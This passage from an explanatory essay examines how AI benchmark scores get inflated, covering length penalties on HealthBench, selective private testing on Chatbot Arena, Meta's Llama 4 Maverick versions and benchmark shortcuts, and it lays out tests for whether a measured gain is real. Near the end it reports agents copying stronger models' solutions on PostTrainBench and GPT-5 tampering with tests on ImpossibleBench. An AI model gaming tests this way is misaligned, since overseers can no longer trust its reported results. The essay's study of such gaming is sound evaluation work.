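| Comparison, without extended reasoning | Lead in raw score | Price per 500 characters that produces a tie | Price in OpenAI's rule |
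|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench Hard | 3.3 | 0.7 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench Professional | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.47 |

GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes KMed-31B at less than a fifth of the official length penalty, so almost any serious penalty puts it ahead. The second comparison is much closer. Claude Opus 5 scored 67.94 on HealthBench Professional before adjustment and 57.76 after, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 62.36 to 59.08. If OpenAI had set the penalty at 1 point instead of 1.47, Claude Opus 5 would have stayed ahead. Because a modest change in the penalty reverses their order, an evaluator has little basis for saying which of these two is better.

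### Longer answers that deserve their points

Length and content usually increase together, as they did in Lin's exam answers, which makes it hard to decide how much to deduct for length. A correction that treats the whole relationship between length and score as bias would also remove points earned for content.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tried to measure the relationship between answer length and score directly. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. Median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,520 for the other. Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of about 2.9 points per 500 characters.

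This is close to OpenAI's length penalty of 2.99 for the original HealthBench, but the similarity means little because the answers here were in Chinese, where 500 characters hold far more content than in English. The same penalty per character is therefore a smaller penalty per idea in Chinese.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that asking for detail changes what an answer contains as well as how long it is, so their slope reflects both. They applied the slope to ten models and treated the result only as a check on whether the ranking was sensitive to length. The order didn't change on cases built from real laboratory reports. On standardized cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3 when its score fell from 0.453 to 0.407. They had fixed their adjustment method before testing the models, so they couldn't have picked one that favored a particular system.

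Padding answers with empty text and measuring the change in score would isolate the reward for length itself. Subtracting that reward from scores would correct for length without penalizing useful content. Neither this test nor any regression on scores would show how much readers mind a long answer.

### Writing to the penalty

A developer who knows the formula can optimize for the adjusted score, as with any other score. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the prompts it gives its models, but a developer can still set a length target, as TietAI did for MDIA, or keep whichever version of a model has the best adjusted score. Either approach may improve the product if the text it removes is padding.

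NAVER's developers compared training on separate verdicts for each criterion with training on a single rating for the whole rubric. They tested both methods on HealthBench Hard after 200 training steps, with extended reasoning turned on.

| Reward | Positive criteria met in training | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 89.6% | 56.19 | 3.82 |
| Single rating | 72.9% | 50.50 | 31.94 |

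Marking each criterion separately produced a higher raw score than giving a single rating, but the answers were about twice as long. The figures imply that these longer answers averaged about 8,700 characters. The developers chose the single rating, which seems sensible, since few patients would want the longer answers.

But the score of 3.82 also shows a fault in the rule. Under the formula, an empty answer with a raw score of zero receives a bonus of 100 × 0.0000784 × 2,000 = 15.7 points. It would beat a model that earned more than half of the available points and come within 3 points of the adjusted score for Gemma 4 31B. This is another case of extremal Goodhart. A constant adjustment per character may be reasonable for answers near 2,000 characters, but makes little sense for answers that are empty or four times that length. An evaluator could avoid the problem by withholding the bonus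 from answers below some minimum score.

The penalty also does little to discourage a model from adding sentences just because they might match a rubric criterion. In the ibuprofen example, the warning about the kidneys is worth 0.3 out of 2.9, or about 10 points. A 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.3 points under the HealthBench Professional penalty and by 0.8 under the HealthBench Hard penalty. Adding a sentence that might satisfy such a criterion therefore raises the expected score if its chance of success is above about 3% on HealthBench Professional or 8% on HealthBench Hard. A model tuned to the adjusted score would drop its long introductions but keep its list of possible warnings.

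A length adjustment penalizes useful content that the rubric's author didn't think of. Suppose an answer tells the user which symptoms should prompt a call to a doctor, and the rubric has no criterion for that. The advice wouldn't affect the unadjusted score, but it would lower the adjusted one, so tuning a model to the adjusted score would tend to remove it.

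## How public leaderboards steer developers toward what is measured

Developers who tune a model to a score usually expect others to compare that score with those of rival models. Leaderboards publish these comparisons as rankings, and Reiter argues in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that a high position is worth real money, especially from investors. Competition for rank can produce scores that overstate a model's quality, even if the graders are honest and no questions have leaked. Developers can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or concentrate on the abilities the leaderboard tests and neglect the rest.

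### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,200. Voters on a leaderboard rate each variant with a standard error of 10 points, so one might come out at 1,193 and another at 1,208. The developer publishes only the highest rating. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the published rating will average about 1,215. A rival who submits a single model with a true rating of 1,210 will still rank lower about two times out of three.

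| Variants tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The same luck inflated the validation scores of optimized prompts. Collecting four times as many votes halves the standard error and therefore the excess.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest rating tends to pick a better model. If the ten true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's measured rating will be about 34 points above the average, and only about 7 of those points will be luck. The other 27 or so reflect voters' actual preference for that variant.

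### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers used this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, the voting site since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combines several data sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had asked the organizers why one of those models appeared so rarely.

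"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 anonymous model variants on Chatbot Arena that seemed to come from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them. A developer could test several variants, see the results privately and publish a rating only for the one it released.

The two sides disagree about how much this helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants vary, and that it mixes luck with real differences between models. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That matches the last entry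 in the table above, so it is believable for luck alone when ratings are fairly precise.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each extended about 21 points in either direction, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from this variation. With intervals that wide, the best of ten identical copies would on average be rated about 17 points too high.

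When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena considers it healthy for developers to choose between versions by score, because a good benchmark should help them find their best model. That defense is fair if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

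When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version of Maverick that people could download was different, and LMArena ranked it below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

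LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one as experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

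Voters liked the experimental version, and more votes would only have confirmed that, so the kind of luck shown in the table can't explain this episode. Style control can remove part of the advantage a model gets from length and formatting, but the adjusted rating still applies only to the model that voters rated.

### Which rules have changed

Singh and colleagues recommended several reforms. The table compares three of them with the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

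| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares results for unreleased models privately, and the developer can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity, with no stated number |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

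The last change answers a finding that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

The policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer can get a rating listed shortly before a model's full release, but must confirm in writing that the public will receive the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the listed one from the leaderboard until voters have rated the public version. The undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules and the permission to test several variants.

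Arena's main protection against lucky ratings is to collect fresh votes after release. Under an earlier policy, LMArena called a rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the site had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. Under the 2026 policy, the site marks the rating of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, a number the policy doesn't specify.

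If a model's rating includes votes from before its release, new votes reduce the selection bias only gradually. With 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 from after, 60% of the bias would remain, or between 6 and 7 of Arena's 11 points. A rating based only on the new votes would have no selection bias. Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when a lead of a few points means little.

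### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every question users put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of matches that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. One month's questions help a developer prepare for the next month's because some of them recur. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

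To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different proportions of it. They tested the copies on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
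|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while exam accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena. Arena objects that the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge rather than human votes.

The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the improvement wasn't real. Practice answering people's questions probably wouldn't teach a model much law or chemistry, so its accuracy on an exam could stay flat even if it had become more helpful. A better test would use questions from people who don't visit Arena, because Arena's users tend to be software developers.

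### Why developers neglect untested tasks

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe this specialization with a mathematical model. An evaluator wants AI models to serve the public, and a developer wants a high score. The value of an AI model θ to the public is

U(θ) = the sum over all tasks f of μ(f) × f(θ)

where f(θ) is how well the model does on task f, and μ(f) is the task's social relevance, roughly how often people need it.

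Neither side knows every task that matters. The evaluator has test questions for only some of them. The developer may know of others, perhaps from its private safety tests, but doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has. They act in this order:

1. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses which model to build.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and posts the score. The developer's payoff is the score, and the evaluator's is U.

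If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer does best by training for those alone. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed test that omits some of the tasks that matter cannot guarantee the best outcome for the public. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden collection, the developer does best by preparing for each task according to how likely it seems to come up. The developer may then train for a task the evaluator has never thought of.

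In an invented example, users need three skills equally from a medical chatbot: checking drug safety, explaining test results and answering in Spanish. The evaluator asks no questions in Spanish. The developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the skills, and performance on each is the square root of its share, so extra effort brings diminishing returns.

| What the developer expects | Effort on drugs, results and Spanish | Score on the evaluator's tasks | Value to users |
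|---|---|---|---|
| A published test with no Spanish | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| A hidden test, with Spanish half as likely as each other skill | 44%, 44%, 11% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| A hidden test, with all three equally likely | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

When the evaluator publishes the tasks, the developer produces the chatbot with the highest score and the worst overall quality. Hiding the tasks leads to a better chatbot even though the evaluator still can't test Spanish, because the developer doesn't know Spanish is untested and so still has a reason to improve it.

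The benefit depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that with one hidden task per test, the public's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × TV

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' true relevance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The public can't lose more than B from any choice of model, so the guarantee is informative only when TV is below a quarter.

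### Hidden tasks wear out

A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use more. But if the developer sees the tasks after each round, it gradually learns what the evaluator tests. With k tasks per round and N tasks in total, the limit on the loss after t rounds becomes

4B × kt / (kt + N)

This version assumes that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with expectations that match the tasks' true relevance. With 400 tasks in total and 10 in each round, the guarantee provides no assurance after 14 rounds, or a little over a year of monthly tests. With one task per round, the guarantee would last ten times as long, but readers could hardly rely on the scores.

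Writing new questions about the same tasks prevents memorization, but the developer still learns that Spanish is never tested. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look for missing tasks, through user complaints or audits, and add them to the test. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator began with questions on only four of eight underlying skills. The public's loss kept growing if the evaluator added no tasks, but rose at first and then declined if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and added new ones slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

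The model assumes that the developer cares only about its expected score and reasons consistently about what the test might contain. Real developers also hear from paying customers, who may demand good Spanish whether or not a leaderboard tests it. The evaluator has to find the gaps in its own tests and often works slowly. HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

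Hidden tests may even widen the gap between score and usefulness. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, with language models making the developers' decisions. Replacing public tests with hidden ones brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and moved them further from it on three. On a clinical benchmark, for instance, the hidden questions gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning. The developers' models were already strong at reasoning, so their scores rose even though they were no better for customers. The researchers chose how the hidden questions would differ from the public ones, so the ten-to-three split isn't a forecast. But the result does give evaluators a reason to check that a hidden test measures the same mix of skills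 as the public one.

### The easiest way to raise a score

Developers may not improve their models at the tested task if there is an easier way to get a high score. Shashwat Goel argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it. People and training algorithms both tend toward the easiest method, which often doesn't require the ability the benchmark is named after.

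Writers of multiple-choice tests often add the wrong options artificially, so the correct one can stand out. Goel and his colleagues trained a simple classifier on the options alone to measure how much this helps in picking the answer. Goel also reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, can be answered without seeing the images. Other researchers found that ARC-AGI 1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning, could be treated as an image-processing problem.

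Goel's newest example is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can do AI research. An agent gets ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model. In that time, the most promising method is to find worked solutions by a stronger model online and train the small model to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two leading systems when Goel wrote, did this in most runs. A developer of the world's strongest model couldn't use this method, because there would be no stronger model to copy, yet people interpret the benchmark as a sign of whether AI could improve itself.

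Goel also criticizes the habit of keeping only the questions a current model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 70% of a large collection correctly, and the benchmark designer keeps only the other 30%. The model now scores 0%. If its mistakes were random, a different model of the same ability would score 70% on the remaining questions. Mistakes are never entirely random, since some questions are harder, but even partly random mistakes make later progress look faster than it is.

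Goel argues that a shortcut in a benchmark matters even if current models don't use it, because models will start to once the benchmark becomes popular enough for developers to optimize against it. He wants designers to optimize against their own benchmarks before release, by training a small model on similar questions or asking a coding agent to find exploits. He also suggests imagining a model trained to score 90% on the benchmark and asking what it still couldn't do.

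Goel's rule describes heavily optimized benchmarks better than benchmarks in general. The rule applies only when a shortcut exists and developers find it before they find a real improvement. If a designer closes the shortcuts, the easiest way to raise the score may be to make the model better at the task. Goel accepts that hard benchmarks can usefully guide the field.

### When a target does good

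Dave and colleagues call benchmarks some of the most influential coordination devices in modern AI research, because a lasting benchmark defines what counts as progress and gives researchers a shared goal. For example, a test of Spanish medical questions could lead several companies to fix a weakness that none had noticed. Without a public target, they might spend the same effort on whatever looks best in a demonstration.

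Working towards a benchmark can also improve abilities that it doesn't test. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of how developers respond to a benchmark's weights. A single activity, such as training on more text, can raise performance on several tasks at once. If the effort that adds 10 points to a tested task also adds 6 to an untested one, targeting even a narrow benchmark brings some wider improvement. The damage from a narrow benchmark is greatest when the two tasks compete for effort, as in the medical chatbot example.

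The evaluator can influence where the effort goes by changing the weights. For a single task, Haupt and colleagues derive the best weight as

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the task's value to society, x is how easily developers can improve on it, s is the noise in its measurement and r is the developer's aversion to risk. A valuable task deserves less weight if its score is mostly noise, because developers will hesitate to invest in an improvement that may not show up. Most benchmarks simply give every question the same weight. In a standard collection of test questions, Haupt and colleagues found few that drew on the kinds of work where workers most want help from AI.

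Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that gains often carry over to similar tasks, but not in full. The research agent's optimized prompts kept only part of their validation gains on new topics. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model also scored higher on HealthBench, which it hadn't trained on, but judges without a rubric still tended to prefer the original model's answers. In the Arena experiment, training improved results on a separate set of questions from Arena users but did not improve exam scores. These studies cover one agent and a few small models, so they can't show how much of a leading model's leaderboard gains will reach its users.

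## Testing whether a measured gain is real

An evaluator can check most explanations for a higher score without a large research budget. Each test in this table changes only one part of the original measurement, and the cheapest tests come first.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat runs and a paired interval | Questions, rubric, grader | Random variation in answers and verdicts | Luck |
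| 2. Second grader | Answers, rubric | Grader | One grader's quirks |
| 3. Breakdown by criterion and length | Answers, verdicts | Only the analysis | A gain from padding or a few easy criteria |
| 4. Independent rubric | Answers, grader | Criteria and weights | A fit to the first rubric's particular choices |
| 5. Rubric-free comparison | Answers, graders | Graders see no rubric | A loss of quality that the rubric doesn't count |
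| 6. Held-out topics and tasks | Both prompts, scoring method | Questions | Memorized or topic-specific help |
| 7. Control prompt | Questions, rubric, grader | Prompt supplies only the rubric's surface features | Presentation alone |
| 8. Outcomes for users | Both versions of the system | People act on the answers | An improvement that only graders notice |

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It scores the answers to 200 test questions with a rubric it wrote itself, using an inexpensive model as the grader. The company looks at which criteria the answers failed, then adds a page of instructions to the prompt. The score on the same questions rises from 58 to 73 out of 100. All the results for this case are invented.

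### 1. Repeat runs and a paired interval

The 15-point gain comes from one set of answers to one set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty in such a result into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces it. Repeat runs can't reduce data variance, which arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of 200 questions would have produced a different average.

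Pairing the scores reduces the effect of data variance. The company subtracts the old score from the new one on each question, which removes much of the variation between hard and easy questions, and calculates

standard error = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions. If s is 30 points, the standard error is 30 / √200 = 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 points. Wang gives an example of how much this matters. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator treats their scores as separate samples. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

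Paying for fresh answers is usually more useful than paying to regrade the same ones. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between fresh sets of answers as between repeat gradings of the same set. But ten answers to each of 200 questions aren't 2,000 independent results, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the company should first average the ten scores for each question. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites a finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for this clustering.

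Graders also vary, even at settings that should make them give the same verdict every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare the same answers ten times at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% at a more random setting. Most of these flips cancel out when results are averaged over hundreds of questions, and the main judge in Ayyagari's study produced the same top group of models every time.

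Repeat gradings show how consistent a judge is only if the judge grades again each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of repeat gradings initially came back identical because the company relaying the requests had stored the first reply and sent it again. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the judges were nearly perfectly consistent.

A narrow interval can still mislead, because it only describes results under the same grader and rubric. It also doesn't account for selection. If the company kept the prompt that scored best out of forty on these 200 questions, the whole interval is probably too high.

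### 2. A grader from another model family

Next, the company gives the same answers and rubric to a model from a different developer. The gain falls to 11 points, with an interval of about 7 to 15.

Adding more questions to the original test could never have revealed this. Anand analyzed 350,000 judgments and measured reliability as the share of the variance in systems' scores that comes from real differences between the systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

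σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems, and σ_sj² is the variance from particular judges favoring particular systems. The formula doesn't include the number of questions. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chat questions, the limit was 0.798 with current judges, just under the conventional standard of 0.8. Five judges could reach the standard with 30 questions.

Anand also calculated how large a difference must be to be likely to hold up with another judge. On MT-Bench this was 0.54 points on a 5-point scale, and all 17 improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller. Those improvements could still be real, because the threshold assumes a generic rubric and comes from 42 quite different systems. Judges probably disagree less about two versions of one prompt, so the threshold may be too strict for that comparison.

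Rankings can change too. Ayyagari tested 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every repeat run with the main judge, but only eight held with every judge. By contrast, Lin's exam graders used detailed rubrics and differed by an average of only 0.021 of full marks within a model family and 0.039 across families. Neither family favored its own answers. A second grader is therefore most useful when the criteria leave room for interpretation.

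The second grader can also make a real gain look smaller by being less accurate. A grader's balanced accuracy, b, is the average of its accuracy on criteria that answers meet and its accuracy on criteria they don't. If neither accuracy differs between the old and new answers, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 2b − 1. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on the harder half of disputed rubric items in which 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%. On such items, a true gain of 15 points would be measured as about 10 by the best judge and less than 2 by the worst.

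The fall from 15 to 11 doesn't show which grader was wrong. The company asks a pharmacist to mark 60 of the criteria the graders disagree on, and the pharmacist agrees with the second grader on 45. This makes it more likely that the first grader gave too much credit than that the second gave too little.

### 3. A breakdown by criterion and length

The company already has every verdict, so it can work out where the points came from at almost no cost.

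| Type of criterion | Gain with the first grader | Gain with the second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts about the medicine | 2 | 2 |
| Warnings and advice to see a doctor | 6 | 4 |
| Coverage of related topics | 4 | 3 |
| Headings and structure | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

Only 2 points of the gain come from medical facts. The average answer has also grown from 2,000 to 3,400 characters, and OpenAI's length penalty for HealthBench Professional would subtract about 4 points for that growth.

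In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) applied the same method to real essays. Three university students of Korean scored six essays by school students and 24 by language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more. Spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 44.7% of that gap, and the models' essays always received full marks for spelling. The school students' essays had the highest or joint-highest average for creativity and natural phrasing. The raters agreed poorly on those qualities, so the evidence that the school students were more creative is weak, but the models' higher total doesn't show that they wrote better in every respect.

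The company can't tell from a breakdown whether the points were deserved. The 6 points for warnings might come from a stock sentence at the end of every answer or from specific advice that a patient needs, so someone has to read a sample of the answers. Graders' explanations are a poor substitute. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a grading tool that records a reason for every verdict, but it warns that models compose these reasons after the fact and that the reasons can't replace human review.

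### 4. An independently written rubric

For this test, the company asks a pharmacist to write a second rubric for the same goal of safe and useful advice about medicines. The pharmacist shouldn't see the first rubric, the new instructions or any of the answers, because they could steer the new criteria toward the old ones.

It helps to first list everything a good answer might need to cover, then choose criteria from across that list. Psychologists call this kind of coverage content validity, and Alaa and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known depression questionnaire. A 1982 review found that the questionnaire covered six of the nine official symptoms well and two in part, but left out agitation. A rubric for answers about medicines could similarly cover side effects thoroughly but omit missed doses.

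With the new rubric and the second grader, the gain is 4 points. If the differences between paired scores vary as much as before, the interval runs from −0.2 to 8.2, so the company can't rule out that the new prompt made no difference.

However, a point may not represent the same difference in quality on both rubrics. If scores under the new rubric vary half as much from answer to answer, a 4-point difference there is as large as an 8-point difference under the old one. The company can check by using both rubrics to score pairs of answers whose quality it knows, such as a correct answer and a copy with a dangerous mistake added. Two rubrics can also omit the same criterion, such as brevity.

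### 5. A comparison without a rubric

Graders now see the old and new answers side by side and choose the better one. The cleanest version of this test removes the rubric and changes nothing else. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this by using the same judging prompt with and without the rubric and the words that referred to it. Without a rubric, the judge implicitly weighs qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, depth and clarity, so the comparison still depends on criteria that the judge chooses.

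In the company's test, graders prefer the new answer on 72% of questions when they have the original rubric and on 48% when they don't. With 200 questions, the interval around 48% runs from 41% to 55%, so graders without the rubric may have no overall preference. The company would need about 2,400 questions to distinguish 48% from an even split. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, even the trained model that came closest to matching its original won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

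There is good evidence that experts judge quality better by comparing outputs in pairs than by scoring them with rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work of three intended quality levels for each of 30 legal tasks. Practicing attorneys then scored the work with expert-written rubrics or compared it in pairs. The correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half as long. The quality levels had to be set in advance because neither method can serve as the standard for judging the other. But *JudgmentBench* created the levels by varying the prompt, and the resulting differences may be unusually easy to notice side by side.

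LLM judges also become more consistent when they make pairwise choices instead of giving ratings. In Anand's study, the switch raised the limit on one judge's reliability to 0.986, although this part of the study covered only 11 systems. It also introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first than when it came second. If the company had always shown the new answer second, a bias of that size would have lowered the new answer's win rate by about 4 points, enough to turn 52% into 48%. Judging each pair in both orders avoids this.

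*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that a preference between two answers comes with no reasons and no standalone grade. Judges who compare pairs may also favor longer answers. Experts working quickly could miss a wrong dose that a specific criterion would have caught, so a win rate near 50% doesn't prove that a rubric's gains are worthless.

Some measured gains pass such tests. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system to find documents, using a rubric based on experts' advice, and then checked whether the researchers had just gamed "our own referee". Two judges rated the final answers from 1 to 10 with a reference answer but no rubric. Their ratings ranked the training methods in the same order as the document-retrieval measures did.

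### 6. Held-out topics and tasks

The company wrote its instructions after studying mistakes on the 200 questions, so it needs questions that it did not use in that work. It can start with new questions about the same medicines, then move to other medicines and finally to other tasks, such as summarizing a leaflet.

On 200 questions about other medicines, the gain is 12 points with the original rubric and grader, and 3 points with the new rubric and the second grader. The instructions evidently help on new questions too, so the company can rule out memorized answers. But the gain may still come from fitting the original rubric, because an instruction to add warnings and headings raises scores under that rubric for any medicine. Held-out questions can reveal overfitting to the old questions, as in the research agent's prompts, but not overfitting to the rubric.

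A test with an answer key is stronger evidence, since a grader's taste can't inflate the score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on science rubrics and found that its accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for a single run. The study reduced this error by averaging four runs, but the gain could still be partly or wholly luck.

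Test questions on the public internet may not stay held out. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter cites a study in which some models with web search scored 15% lower on question-answering benchmarks after the researchers blocked a site that held some of the test data.

### 7. A prompt with only the surface features

The breakdown suggests that much of the gain came from warnings, breadth and layout. To test this, the company writes a control prompt that tells the model to use headings, write about 3,400 characters, mention several risks and advise the user to see a doctor. It contains no facts about medicines and nothing about what users need.

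The control raises the original score by 9 points, and the full instructions raise it by 15. The company shouldn't conclude that the other 6 points come from better content, because the two effects may overlap. Some of the control's gain may also be worth having, since asking for risks can lead the model to mention an important one. Scoring the control's answers with the new rubric would help separate useful warnings from stock phrases.

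A control can also estimate how often a test shows a gain where none exists. Anand generated extra sets of answers from 12 systems without changing anything, so the true difference between two sets from the same system was zero. For a trained model, the equivalent is a second training run with a meaningless reward. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research showing that such rewards can produce substantial gains, in which case less of the measured gain is due to the rubric.

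In programming, researchers can build benchmarks that a model can score well on only by cheating. Reiter describes ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict each other, for example by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Any model that passes must have tampered with the tests, and GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, did so in 76% of cases. Such a clear control is rarely possible for written answers.

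### 8. Outcomes for users

The most direct test is whether people do better with the new version. The company could randomly assign users to the old or new chatbot, give them a realistic problem and have a pharmacist check whether the medicine they choose is safe. Reiter argues for experiments like this, such as measuring how AI tools affect programmers' productivity, and says they are very rare.

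Such trials are rare partly because they are expensive. If 70% of users choose safely with the old version, the company needs about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. A smaller trial could easily miss a real benefit. The trial also has to measure whether users choose safely, not just whether they are satisfied, because confident or flattering answers may raise satisfaction without making users any safer.

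The win rate was 48% and the gain under the new rubric was inconclusive, so the company has little reason to expect a rise of 5 percentage points. It would do better to shorten the answers and repeat the cheaper tests before paying for a trial.

### What the company can conclude

The new instructions reliably help the chatbot meet the original rubric, including on new medicines. However, the first grader was probably too generous, and much of the remaining gain depends on that rubric's criteria. The company can truthfully say that answers now include more of the items on its checklist, but it has no good evidence that they are better or worse overall.

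Dividing the 15 points into 4 from the grader, 7 from the rubric and 4 from quality depends on which change the company makes first. Suppose it also tries the new rubric with the original grader.

| | Original rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 15 | 9 |
| Second grader | 11 | 4 |

Changing the grader first attributes 4 points to the grader and 7 to the rubric, while changing the rubric first attributes 5 to the grader and 6 to the rubric. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because a generous grader makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

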